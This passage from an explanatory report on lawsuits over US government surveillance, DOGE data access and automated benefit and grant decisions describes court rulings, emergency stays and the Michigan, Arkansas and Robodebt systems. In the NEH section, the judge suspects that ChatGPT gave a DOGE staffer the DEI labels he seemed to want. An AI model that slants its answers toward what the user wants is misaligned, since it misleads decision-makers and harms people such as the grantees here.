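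After losing, the women sought the missing evidence. Woodcock approved an accelerated schedule for exchanging documents and questioning witnesses, but by May the parties were arguing about it. The government also demanded information from the plaintiffs, who objected on First Amendment grounds, and the court ruled on those disputes in September. In the meantime, two more observers joined the case. According to *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026), a page by Protect Democracy, a legal group that brought the case, border officers stopped two of the four plaintiffs months later because of an earlier encounter with ICE. If the plaintiffs can prove that connection, it will be strong evidence that agents kept and shared information about them.

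The plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction on October 2, more than seven months after they first sued. They filed their last arguments on October 16, and Protect Democracy's list of the main filings shows no ruling since.

A third case, from July 24, starts with stronger evidence of harm. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), which the Electronic Privacy Information Center and three observers filed in San Diego, alleges that the department has a secret policy of recording protesters. It quotes a memo telling agents to collect images, license plates and other details "in one consolidated form". The observers say the department then retaliated, in part by canceling people's trusted traveler status, which gives faster airport and border checks. The plaintiffs want the court to vacate the policy and bar the department from following it.

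EPIC also relies on the Privacy Act of 1974, which forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights unless an exception applies, such as when the records are part of an authorized law enforcement activity. The government will probably rely on that exception. But the department will find it harder to deny canceling someone's travel status, an official act with a date, than to deny an entry in a database that nobody outside the department has seen.

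### AI and visa holders' social media

Three labor unions led by the United Auto Workers are challenging another kind of monitoring. They allege that the State Department and Homeland Security use AI to search lawfully present noncitizens' social media posts for opinions the government dislikes, and threaten their immigration status. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens* traces the alleged program to "Catch and Revoke", a State Department effort begun in March 2025 to cancel the visas of students it accused of supporting Hamas.

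The unions sued in New York on October 16, 2025, asking the court to declare the program unlawful, cancel the decisions that created it, and stop the agencies from continuing it or using the records it has produced. EFF's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) describes a "vast surveillance apparatus" that includes automated tools and AI.

The government mainly argued that the unions lacked standing to sue. In its *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's office in Manhattan said the unions had not identified any member whom the program had targeted. It relied on *Laird v. Tatum*, a 1972 decision in which the Supreme Court held that people could not sue over Army surveillance of political activity merely because its existence discouraged them from speaking. The unions had cited officials' statements that they were watching "everyone",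 but the government replied that no reasonable person would take such remarks as a threat.

The government now requires some visa applicants to make their social media profiles public. An anonymous union member, worried about a citizenship application, had made one account private and deleted another. The government argued that the member could not challenge the rule because they had never made an account public. As in *Clapper*, taking precautions against surveillance left the member with less of an injury to show, which made the unions' task harder.

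Judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected the government's arguments on October 1, 2026. He found that the unions could sue on behalf of their members and for harm to themselves, and ordered the government to answer the complaint. EFF (2026), which represents the unions, called the ruling a victory, but it came 350 days after the unions sued and decided only that the case could continue. Extensions agreed to by both sides and a rewritten complaint account for some of the delay. As of its last update in mid-November, the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* showed no request for a preliminary injunction and no relief.

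Plaintiffs can lack standing even when the government has announced the policy they are challenging. In 2019 the State Department began requiring almost all visa applicants to list their social media accounts, and two documentary film organizations sued that December. In June 2025 the D.C. Circuit held that they lacked standing because they had not shown that winning would remedy their injury, as Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025) reported.

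### Has publicity made review faster?

| Case | Filed | First significant ruling | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unions (visa holders' posts) | October 16, 2025 | October 1, 2026: may continue | No relief |
| Illinois and Chicago (face scans and other policies) | January 12, 2026 | End of November 2026: dismissed | May refile until February 1, 2027 |
| Hilton (observers in Maine) | February 23, 2026 | March 23, 2026: restraining order refused | Injunction request filed October 2 |
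| EPIC (alleged protester policy) | July 24, 2026 | None reported | No relief reported |

Publicity has led to much earlier lawsuits. The phone records program ran for seven years under court orders before the ACLU could sue with solid evidence, while Illinois sued over Mobile Fortify eight months after agents began using it. But the newer cases have not moved faster once in court. Judges Leon and Pauley both ruled within seven months of the 2013 suits, while Judge Hellerstein took almost a year to decide that the unions could sue.

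Much of the difference comes from what kind of information became public. Snowden leaked an order covering every customer of a named company, so the ACLU could use its phone bill to prove that the NSA was collecting its records. The leaks about Mobile Fortify prove that the app exists, but not what happened to Colleen Fagan's photograph after an agent took it. She knew far more about the technology than Studs Terkel did in 2006, but still had to rely on the government to say what it had kept. So far the government has defeated her with a denial and has not needed the state secrets privilege.

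Courts could shorten this stage by requiring the agency to say, in the first weeks of a case, whether it holds a record of the plaintiff and who has used it. The government's concern about tipping off terrorists is much weaker when agents have openly photographed someone in a parking lot, though the government may still have reason to protect an active investigation. The judge could read the agency's answer privately before deciding whether to stop further use of the record.

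## Appeals and the Supreme Court's emergency orders: the Social Security data case

Within three weeks of the complaint in the lawsuit over Social Security data, officials told a judge under oath who had seen the plaintiffs' records. Ten months later the government admitted that several of their statements were wrong. By then the Supreme Court had lifted the judge's limits on access to the records, giving almost no reasons.

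### Six weeks of open access

On January 20, 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led. DOGE placed small teams inside federal agencies to modernize their technology and look for fraud and waste. The Social Security Administration pays pensions and disability benefits, so it holds the bank details, earnings or medical histories of nearly everyone in the country. Career officials there resisted when DOGE staff asked for sweeping access. Some resigned, and in early February a new acting commissioner gave the team that access.

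The Privacy Act of 1974 lets an agency's employees see personal records only if they need them for their work. Social Security's fraud reviewers normally started with anonymized data and opened individual files only when something looked suspicious. Two unions and a retirees' group sued on February 21. They waited until March 7 to ask for a restraining order, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*. Judge Ellen Hollander granted one on March 20, about six weeks after the access they were challenging began.

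On April 17 Hollander replaced it with a preliminary injunction. Team members who had passed the usual training and background checks could still use anonymized data, and could open particular files if they explained in writing why they needed them. They had to delete the personal data they already held. She had asked repeatedly why the team needed more than this, and found the government's answers "imprecise, contradictory, and insufficient".

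The government appealed immediately. Ten days earlier, the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Maryland, had suspended a similar injunction protecting records at three other agencies. The Social Security Administration (2025) complained that Hollander had repeated the theories behind that suspended injunction.

### Ordinary, expedited and emergency appeals

In an ordinary federal appeal, both sides file written arguments over several months, then three judges usually hear the case and later issue a written opinion. The median time from the notice of appeal to the decision is roughly nine to ten months, according to federal court statistics. A court can expedite an appeal by shortening the deadlines, as the D.C. Circuit and the Supreme Court did for the TikTok law.

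Even an expedited appeal is too slow for a government that wants to resume a program within days, so the government also asks for a stay of the judge's order. That request can pass through three courts in a few weeks. Hollander refused a stay on April 22, the full Fourth Circuit refused one by nine votes to six on April 30, and the government went to the Supreme Court on May 2. The government had also tried to appeal the earlier restraining order in March, but the Fourth Circuit dismissed that appeal because such short-lived orders normally can't be appealed.

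While a court considers whether to grant a stay, it can issue an administrative stay, which freezes the lower court's order for what should be a few days, without first deciding who is likely to win. In a 2024 immigration case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett warned that an administrative stay that lasts too long becomes an ordinary stay that nobody has justified. In a case about records, even a few days could allow all the harm the order was meant to prevent, because copying a database can take less than a day. The government asked both the Fourth Circuit and the Supreme Court for an administrative stay in the Social Security case. Neither court granted one, so the injunction remained in force through May.

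Presidents used to ask the Supreme Court for emergency relief very rarely. The Bush and Obama administrations together did so eight times in 16 years. The first Trump administration asked 41 times in four years, the Biden administration 19 times in four years, and the second Trump administration about 30 times in its first year. The justices gave it at least part of what it wanted in roughly four out of five of the applications they decided that year. The time they took varied widely:

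| Case | Subject | Filed in 2025 | Days to decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump v. J.G.G. | Deporting Venezuelans under a 1798 law | March 28 | 10 | Granted |
| Trump v. Boyle | Firing consumer safety commissioners | July 2 | 21 | Granted |
| Social Security Administration v. AFSCME | DOGE's access to records | May 2 | 35 | Granted |
| Trump v. Wilcox | Firing members of two labor boards | April 9 | 43 | Granted |
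| Trump v. Illinois | Sending the National Guard to Chicago | October 17 | 67 | Refused |
| Trump v. CASA | Birthright citizenship | March 13 | 106 | Granted in part |

In *Wilcox*, Chief Justice Roberts granted an administrative stay on the day the government asked, and it lasted all 43 days.

### Three paragraphs from the Supreme Court

The U.S. Supreme Court suspended Hollander's injunction on June 6 in *Social Security Administration v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees* (2025). In an unsigned, three-paragraph order, the justices listed the four factors for a stay and wrote that, "after review", these favored the government. They did not explain which of the unions' arguments was weak or how waiting would have hurt the government.

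Justice Elena Kagan would have refused the stay. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that the only urgency was that the government "cannot be bothered to wait". She pointed out that the injunction already let the team work with anonymized data. According to SCOTUSblog, the unions had argued that nothing could compensate their members for disclosure, because the harm was the invasion of privacy itself.

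Hollander's two orders had protected the records for 78 days, going by the dates in *Motion for Discovery* (2026), a filing by the unions' lawyers at Democracy Forward. The Supreme Court's stay was to last until the appeal and any later petition to the justices had ended. The Fourth Circuit heard the appeal in September 2025 and ruled seven months later. Although the appeal concerned only what should happen while the lawsuit continued, Hollander paused the lawsuit for eight months because she did not want to put the government through discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) until she knew the case would survive.

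### What officials had told the judge

On January 16, 2026, the government filed a "Notice of Corrections to the Record". Swift (2026), a lawyer for the unions, forwarded it to the appeals court in *AFSCME v. SSA*. It described events that Hollander had not known about when she ruled:

| Date in 2025 | In court | At the agency |
|---|---|---|
| February 21 | The unions sue | |
| March 3 | | A team member emails an encrypted file to Homeland Security and copies in two DOGE associates outside the agency |
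| March 7 | The unions ask for a restraining order | Team members start sharing data through Cloudflare, an outside server the agency had not approved |
| March 17 | | The sharing through Cloudflare ends |
| March 20 | Hollander grants the restraining order | |
| March 24 | The acting commissioner swears that the team's access has ended | A team member searches personal records that morning; access ends around noon |
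| April 9 | | A team member gets a call center account that can open personal data, and keeps it until June 11 |

The agency believes the encrypted file held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, but it can't open the file to check. It also doesn't know whether the two associates had the password, what data went to Cloudflare, or whether that data is still there.

The government also disclosed that a political advocacy group had asked two team members to analyze state voter rolls. The group hoped to find fraud and overturn election results. One of the team members signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with the group and sent it on March 24. Bisignano (2026), the commissioner since May 2025, told the Senate Finance Committee's chairman that an exhaustive search had found no evidence that the group received any data. He added that the man who signed the agreement, by then the agency's acting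 chief information officer, had left in June 2025.

The law professor Vladeck, in *Bonus 203*, counted six material misrepresentations in the government's statements to Hollander. The agency maintains that its officials believed their statements at the time. If so, they did not know what the team was doing, which undermines the government's argument that team members were ordinary employees working under supervision.

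The encrypted email and the Cloudflare sharing both came after the unions sued but before Hollander issued any order. A restraining order on the day of the complaint would have prevented both, if the team had obeyed it. The unions waited two weeks to ask for one. Hollander then took 13 days to rule, which is quick for a judge who holds a hearing and writes a 137-page opinion, but longer than the ten days of sharing on Cloudflare.

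### Why copied data is hard to call back

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not know that a copy exists. Suppose an analyst exports the bank details of 1,000 pensioners and emails the spreadsheet to two colleagues. There are now copies on the analyst's laptop, in three mailboxes and in the nightly backups of those mailboxes. One colleague merges the list with another agency's data and takes a new job. A judge who orders deletion a year later has to identify every copy, reach everyone who holds one, and trust their word that they have deleted it. The pensioners can change their bank accounts, but not their dates of birth or medical histories.

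Two whistleblowers have alleged that much larger copies exist. Charles Borges, then the agency's chief data officer, reported in August 2025 that DOGE staff had copied a database of every Social Security number ever issued, more than 450 million in all. He said they made the copy shortly after the Supreme Court's stay and put it in a cloud system the agency did not oversee. The government replied that there was no evidence anyone had compromised the data, but Borges could not check because he was locked out of the system. In January 2026 a second whistleblower reported that a former DOGE engineer had told coworkers he had copies of two agency databases, at least one on a thumb drive, and planned to share them with his new employer.

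No court has tested either allegation. If Borges is right, the most serious copying happened because the Supreme Court lifted the injunction. If he is wrong, the agency should be able to prove it with access logs, which the unions could request in discovery.

### Could a later ruling repair the harm?

The Fourth Circuit finally ruled on April 10, 2026, canceling the injunction by nine votes to six. In the opinions published as *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026), Heytens, Wilkinson and their colleagues disagreed about almost everything else.

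The unions won on standing. The government argued that it made no difference which of its employees saw the records. Judge Toby Heytens compared this to a psychiatrist handing a patient's private journal to the office janitor, which harms the patient as soon as the janitor reads it, even if he never tells anyone. Plaintiffs in other privacy cases can use this reasoning if they can prove that someone without authority opened their files, though the women photographed in Maine still lack that proof.

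But Heytens held that the unions had not shown irreparable harm, because a later ruling might provide two remedies. The Privacy Act allows damages for intentional or willful violations, and a judge could order the small team to destroy what it had taken. He said the unions had not explained why these remedies would be inadequate.

The damages are probably worth little. In *FAA v. Cooper*, a 2012 case about a pilot whose HIV status one agency had disclosed to another, the Supreme Court held that the Privacy Act compensates only for proven financial loss. A retiree whose psychiatric records a stranger had read would get nothing without proof that she lost money. Deletion is a better remedy in principle, but the agency had already admitted that it could not trace some of the data. Heytens called the admissions "alarming" but held that he had to judge the injunction on the record Hollander had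 in April 2025. Judge Robert King objected in dissent that this rewarded the government for giving her false information. Hollander had rejected the risk of misuse as too speculative because she did not know that some data had already been mishandled.

The judges also disagreed about how to estimate a plaintiff's chance of winning. In the earlier case about three other agencies, Judge Julius Richardson had reasoned that a plaintiff with a 75 percent chance on each of five independent issues has only a 24 percent chance of winning them all (0.75 to the fifth power). Government lawyers can usually raise several defenses, so this approach would make preliminary injunctions much harder to get. Heytens and eight colleagues rejected it. The multiplication is valid only if the issues are independent, and in one lawsuit they often aren't. For example, a judge who thinks DOGE staff should not have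 read the files is more likely to find both that the reading was an injury and that it broke the Privacy Act.

Three days after the decision, Hollander lifted her pause and allowed discovery, according to the Maryland federal court's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026). The Social Security Administration responded in its *Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order as Improvidently Granted* (2026) that the case was moot because the agency no longer had a DOGE team. Hollander rejected that motion on June 26 (Hollander, *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*, 2026). By then, 490 days after the unions sued, she had still not issued a final ruling on whether the access was lawful.

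A New York judge has answered that question for a different agency, the Office of Personnel Management, which gave DOGE staff access to millions of federal employees' records from January 2025. The agency argued that the lawsuit was moot because it had withdrawn the access and tightened security, but Judge Denise Cote replied that it could reverse those changes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*. On October 20, 2026, she ruled that the agency had violated the Privacy Act. Many DOGE staff had left by then, according to *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which opposed the government in the case. The plaintiffs still want the government to delete any copies those staff hold, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE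 access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). Cote has yet to decide the remedy.

### How far an unexplained order binds other judges

Six of the Fourth Circuit's judges thought the Supreme Court's three-paragraph order had already settled the appeal. They relied on *Trump v. Boyle*, where the justices wrote in July 2025 that their emergency orders are "not conclusive as to the merits" but should inform how judges use their discretion "in like cases". Richardson reasoned that the same case is the closest possible "like case". He argued that the justices had predicted a government win on appeal when they suspended the injunction, and that a lower court could not contradict them.

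Judge James Wynn, writing for five judges, replied that the justices had predicted the outcome of the case without deciding it. They had suspended the injunction until the Fourth Circuit ruled, which would have been pointless if that court could rule only one way. When considering a stay, the justices also ask whether they want to take the case themselves, so a stay may reflect a plan to change the law rather than a judgment under existing law. Wynn's argument fits the purpose of a stay better. But a district judge who ignores such an order can expect a quick reversal, and one who tries to follow an unexplained order has to guess what it covers. That matters most in later cases involving other agencies and databases.

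### Trump v. CASA and people who have not sued

Three weeks after the Social Security order, the Supreme Court also limited whom an injunction can protect. On his first day in office, Trump had ordered agencies to deny citizenship to some children born in the United States, depending on their parents' immigration status. Judges in three states blocked the order nationwide. In *Trump v. CASA*, the government asked the justices to narrow those injunctions, but not to rule on whether the order was legal.

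Justice Barrett wrote for a 6–3 majority that federal courts probably have no power to issue universal injunctions, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone. The Judiciary Act of 1789 gave judges the kinds of remedies that English courts of equity used at the time, and she found nothing like a universal injunction among them. A judge may give the plaintiffs complete relief, even if others happen to benefit, but may not go further. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the government could now keep applying an unlawful policy to everyone who had not sued.

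The limit could be awkward to apply to databases, because an order protecting only the unions' seven million members would require Social Security to separate their files from everyone else's. The unions might have to hand over their membership lists for that. Hollander could reasonably hold that complete relief requires keeping the team out of the whole database.

Plaintiffs can still seek wider protection in other ways. One person can sue on behalf of a class of people in the same position. Thirteen days after *CASA*, a New Hampshire judge provisionally approved a class of affected children and blocked the citizenship order for all of them. A state can argue that only a broad order will prevent its own losses. The *CASA* majority also left open whether the Administrative Procedure Act lets judges cancel an agency's decision for everyone.

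Judges have continued to use that last power. In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, Sooknanan (2026) ruled in June 2026 on a central database that several agencies had built from citizens' private information, including Social Security numbers. She vacated the changes to SAVE, Homeland Security's system for checking people's status, that had made the database possible. On July 8, the Department of Homeland Security objected in its *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026) that she had taken away a tool already in use for more than six months.

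### Correcting judges or letting programs run

Defenders of the emergency orders say that someone has to decide what happens during the years before a final ruling. Any of more than 600 district judges can halt a national policy, and a president's term lasts only four years. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in *CASA* that the Supreme Court should often give the country a single answer for the period before a final ruling. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, concurring in the Fourth Circuit, warned that using stays too rarely would be "anarchic".

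The DOGE cases give this view some support. Judges reached conflicting results on similar facts. In *AFL-CIO v. Department of Labor*, for example, a judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused an injunction for lack of irreparable harm three weeks after the Supreme Court's order. Three Fourth Circuit judges who had wanted to keep Hollander's injunction in April 2025 later voted to cancel it. But one of their reasons was that the suspended injunction was protecting nobody, so their votes are not fully independent evidence that the justices were right.

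Critics answer that the orders let contested programs finish before anyone rules on their legality. That fits the Social Security case. The team needed the records for a limited time, the stay covered that time, and the government later cited the team's disappearance as a reason to end the lawsuit. The argument for correcting a judge is also weakest when her order leaves the government most of what it needs, as Hollander's did. Heytens had noted in 2025 that the government could not convincingly explain how waiting would harm it.

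Even a page of reasons from the Supreme Court would have helped. The government's later corrections undermine the stay if the justices thought the team was working under normal supervision, but they hardly matter if the justices thought the unions lacked standing. The unions could have asked the justices to reconsider if the stay rested on the assumption about supervision, but they had no way of knowing whether it did.

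## Automated decisions about benefits and grants

In March 2025, two DOGE employees were reviewing the grants of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds research, archives and public history. In the first three days of April, they canceled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. ChatGPT wrote the reasons for many of the cancellations. A judge suspended the cancellations less than four months later. That was too slow for many of the scholars who had lost grants, but courts had taken much longer to deal with automated systems in Michigan, Arkansas and Australia.

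### One question for ChatGPT

Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh had no experience of government, grants or the humanities when DOGE recruited them. By the time they met NEH's leaders on March 12, the agency's staff had started rating every grant awarded since January 2021 by how closely it related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that President Trump had told agencies to stop funding. Fox wanted more grants to cancel, so he used ChatGPT on those that the staff had marked "N/A".

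Judge Colleen McMahon described Fox's method in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). For each grant, Fox gave ChatGPT a short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to start with yes or no and explain its answer in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and neither man read any of the applications.

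Such a broad question produced some strange answers. ChatGPT marked a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses as DEI because it would give insight into Jewish thought. It also marked a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs and a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes as DEI. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had given the answers Fox seemed to want. She had no test to confirm this, and the words "at all" in the question may be enough to explain many of the answers.

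Fox gave the combined list to NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, without telling him about ChatGPT. On April 1 McDonald asked him to spare any grant whose stated reason showed no connection to DEI, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Fox then emailed the termination notices from an account outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

ChatGPT probably affected the reasons given for the cancellations more than the choice of which grants to cancel. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. It also canceled grants that nobody had marked as DEI, because the previous administration had awarded them. A more accurate tool would therefore have saved few projects. Fox used ChatGPT to produce a separate reason for each grant within three weeks, which made a mass cancellation look as if someone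 had reviewed the projects one by one.

### An injunction that paid nobody

Three scholarly associations sued on May 1, 2025, and the Authors Guild and seven grantees followed on May 12. On July 25, Judge McMahon suspended the grant cancellations for all the grantees the Guild sought to represent and barred NEH from spending their money on anything else, but she did not order NEH to pay them. The Guild told its members that the agency was refusing to release more funds during the lawsuit and encouraged them to keep working if they could.

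The government had given the court 27 documents about the cancellations, none of which mentioned ChatGPT or showed who had chosen which grants to cancel. In December McMahon ruled that this record was incomplete, and in January 2026 the government produced about 3,700 more documents. It withheld another 96 until she ordered their release in February, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

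In July McMahon thought the plaintiffs had not shown that DOGE probably exceeded its authority. Given the new evidence, she ruled on May 7, 2026, that it had, because DOGE employees had made decisions that Congress gave to NEH's chairperson. She also found that the cancellations punished disfavored viewpoints and discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. She permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations.

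The judgment came 400 days after Fox sent most of the notices. One plaintiff, Elizabeth Kadetsky, had won $60,000 to write a book about a temple theft and the antiquities trade. NEH required her to take a year's leave from Penn State, starting on May 1, 2025. McMahon ruled one week after that year would have ended.

NEH began reinstating awards in June 2026, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (2026). Its *Award Reinstatement Instructions* allowed organizations that had finished their projects anyway to seek reimbursement if they had kept records of their costs. NEH (2026) gave grantees until November 30 to respond without requesting an extension, and warned that it could refuse some requests. The government appealed to the Second Circuit on July 6, and the appeal was still pending in late August.

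### Two courts for one canceled grant

McMahon avoided ordering payment because of the Tucker Act, an 1887 law that sends most contract claims against the federal government for more than $10,000 to the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money, but outside bid protests it has little power to issue injunctions, and it cannot hear a claim based on the First Amendment. A district court can cancel an unlawful decision but can't enforce a contract to pay. Many grants are both an official decision and something like a contract, so judges have to decide whether to treat a case as a challenge to the decision or as a contract claim.

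The Supreme Court moved that line in 2025 with two emergency orders. In *Department of Education v. California*, a judge had told the Education Department to keep paying for teacher-training programs it had canceled. On April 4 the justices voted 5–4 to suspend his order, reasoning that the Administrative Procedure Act does not let a district judge enforce a contractual duty to pay money.

In the second case, a Massachusetts judge ruled in June 2025 that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had ended hundreds of medical research grants unlawfully, calling the terminations "void and illegal", as Waldman (2025) reported in *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration's Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*. On August 21, in *NIH v. American Public Health Association*, the Supreme Court suspended part of his ruling. Four justices would have left all of it in force and four would have suspended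 all of it, so Justice Barrett's view decided the outcome. She thought the judge could cancel the internal guidance that had led to the terminations, but that challenges to the terminations themselves probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. The August order also suggested that most of the justices expected lower courts to treat the April order as binding, according to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Stays District Court Order Vacating NIH Grant Terminations* (2025).

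A researcher may therefore need one court to cancel the policy and another to recover the money. She generally can't use both at once, because a statute bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a case while the same plaintiff has a suit over the same facts in another court. Barrett accepted that some plaintiffs would have to sue in one court and then the other. If the government's appeal in the humanities case takes the usual nine or ten months, a plaintiff whom NEH still refuses to pay might have to wait until spring 2027, two years after the cancellations, to sue for the money.

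The rule can also take away relief that a plaintiff already has. In June 2025, University of California researchers won an injunction with two parts. One covered grants that agencies had ended by form letter, and the other covered grants they had ended because of the researchers' perceived viewpoint. The Ninth Circuit left both parts in force on August 21. But on December 23 it suspended the form-letter part because of the NIH order, according to the researchers' *Motion for Reconsideration or Reconsideration En Banc* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *9th Cir. Narrows Injunction Over UC Grants* (2025) reported that the government could now withhold millions of dollars.

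Yet less than three weeks earlier, the same appeals court had left in place an injunction over school mental health grants. Bloomberg Law's *Education Department Halt on Mental Health Grants Still Blocked* (2025) explained that the states in that case wanted only to cancel the decisions to end the grants and did not ask for money. *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026) reported that in August 2026 another appeals court blocked a mass freeze on environmental and infrastructure grants but held that judges could not force agencies to pay them. Lawyers can sometimes keep a case in district court by choosing their requests carefully, but their clients may then win without the agency having to pay the grant yet.

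On November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the California researchers' case, CBS News reported in *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. The government's petition concerned the First Amendment, so even a ruling might not have settled which court should hear claims for money.

The division can reasonably be defended. Once the government has paid out a grant, it may never recover the money, even if it wins in court, while a grantee who wins later can still collect from the government. In the teacher-training case, the justices also noted that the states could afford to keep the programs running in the meantime. A writer on unpaid leave is much less likely to have the money to keep working until the case is decided.

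It also means, oddly, that a grantee can get faster help against deliberate discrimination than against a software mistake. Suppose an agency uses a chatbot to find duplicate grants, and it wrongly matches a study of river flooding with a study of flooded basements, so the agency cancels both. The agency wasn't targeting the researchers' views, so they have no First Amendment claim like the one that succeeded in the humanities case. Their best argument is that the decision was careless, and after the 2025 orders they would probably have to make a contract claim in the slower court.

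### Michigan and the averaged paycheck

Earlier systems made mistakes without using a chatbot. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, software that could accuse people of fraud without human involvement. One of its methods was to average a worker's earnings over a quarter. If a roofer earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost his job, he would correctly report no income for the other nine weeks. The software would assume he had earned $400 every week and flag all nine reports as fraudulent.

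MiDAS then sent questions to the person's online account, which many people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If the person did not answer within ten days, the software could treat the silence as proof of fraud. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

The United Auto Workers and several of the accused sued in federal court in April 2015. That August, without a court order, the agency stopped letting the software decide cases alone. In a 2017 settlement, it agreed to review past cases. It found that 93 percent of 22,427 fully automated accusations were wrong. The error rate was 44 percent when staff had played some part, so a quick human check also gave little protection.

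Compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman, whose tax refunds the agency had seized, sued in September 2015. The courts took until 2019 to decide that he had met a six-month deadline, and until July 2022 to decide that the state constitution allowed damages. Three months later, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge approved the settlement in early 2024.

### Home care in Arkansas

In January 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set how many hours of home care it would pay for. Nurses, who had previously used their own judgment, now asked a long list of questions, and the software used some of the answers to put each person in one of 23 groups. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32, and the nurse could not tell her why.

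Legal Aid of Arkansas heard from many people with similar cuts and sued in state court in January 2017. Within weeks Judge Wendell Griffen restored the plaintiffs' hours. He readily found irreparable harm, because people were missing meals and lying in soiled clothes. The state's highest court upheld his order that November.

The lawsuit also revealed that the vendor had installed a version of the software that left out diabetes and had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people. Griffen's decision did not depend on those mistakes. In May 2018 he stopped the state from using the algorithm for anyone because officials had not properly told the public about it before adopting the rule. Arkansas tried to bring it back through an emergency rule, which he also blocked, and the state moved to a different system in 2019.

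### Robodebt

Australia averaged people's income as Michigan had, but on a national scale. From 2016, under a scheme Australians called Robodebt, its welfare agency divided people's yearly income from tax records by 26 to estimate what they had earned each fortnight. If the estimate differed from what they had reported at the time, the agency told them to prove it wrong, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Those who could not received a debt notice.

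The Australian government's own lawyers had advised in 2014 that relying on averaged annual income alone to establish debts would be unlawful without a new law. An average of a year's income does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so it could not prove a debt. The government conceded that point in the Federal Court on November 27, 2019, in the case of Deanna Amato, who had lost a tax refund of about A$1,700. It had stopped relying on averages alone a week earlier.

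| System | Start | People affected | First relief | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | October 2013 | About 40,000 wrongly accused | August 2015: agency stops fully automated accusations | About $21 million in refunds, then $20 million in damages |
| Arkansas algorithm | January 2016 | About 8,000 in the program | Early 2017 for the plaintiffs; May 2018 for everyone | None from the 2018 ruling |
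| Robodebt | 2016, after a trial in 2015 | About 433,000 with unlawful debts | November 2019: government stops and concedes | Refunds of over A$700 million; A$112 million in a 2020 settlement; A$475 million more agreed in 2025 |

Only Michigan's review produced a clear error rate. Arkansas never measured how often its software got the hours wrong. In Australia, a debt based on averaging alone had no legal basis, even if the amount was correct. The government refunded the money, but two mothers told a royal commission that their sons had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

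### Why the older systems lasted so long

People often did not know that software had made the decision. A letter from the unemployment agency looked as if an official had examined the file, and someone who had made an honest mistake on a form years earlier might assume that the official was right. In Michigan, many people first learned of the accusation when money was taken from their wages, after the deadline for an ordinary appeal had passed.

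Most of the losses were also too small to justify a lawsuit. Amato's refund would have paid for only a few hours of a lawyer's time, and her case went ahead because Victoria Legal Aid represented her for free. Hundreds of thousands of such debts added up to about A$1.7 billion, but each person had to decide whether to challenge their own.

People who did challenge these decisions could win without changing anything for others. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of Australia's administrative tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish those rulings, and the government avoided a precedent from a higher court by accepting them without appeal. When Madeleine Masterton sued in the Federal Court in early 2019, the agency recalculated her debt as zero and argued there was nothing left to decide. Andrew Porwancher, an Arizona professor with a humanities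 grant, won his own injunction on July 25, 2025, but NEH canceled his grant again a week later.

It is harder for a government to end a group case by reversing its decision for one person. McMahon's final order protects every grantee in the class, so the government can't end that case by restoring one person's award. In the Netherlands, campaign groups were able to challenge the whole of SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud.

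The humanities case also moved faster because the grantees all learned of their loss within three days, from nearly identical emails. Their professional associations could compare the notices and hire lawyers immediately. In Arkansas the loss was just as obvious, since an aide who had come every evening stopped coming. One legal aid office there saw enough clients to recognize the pattern.

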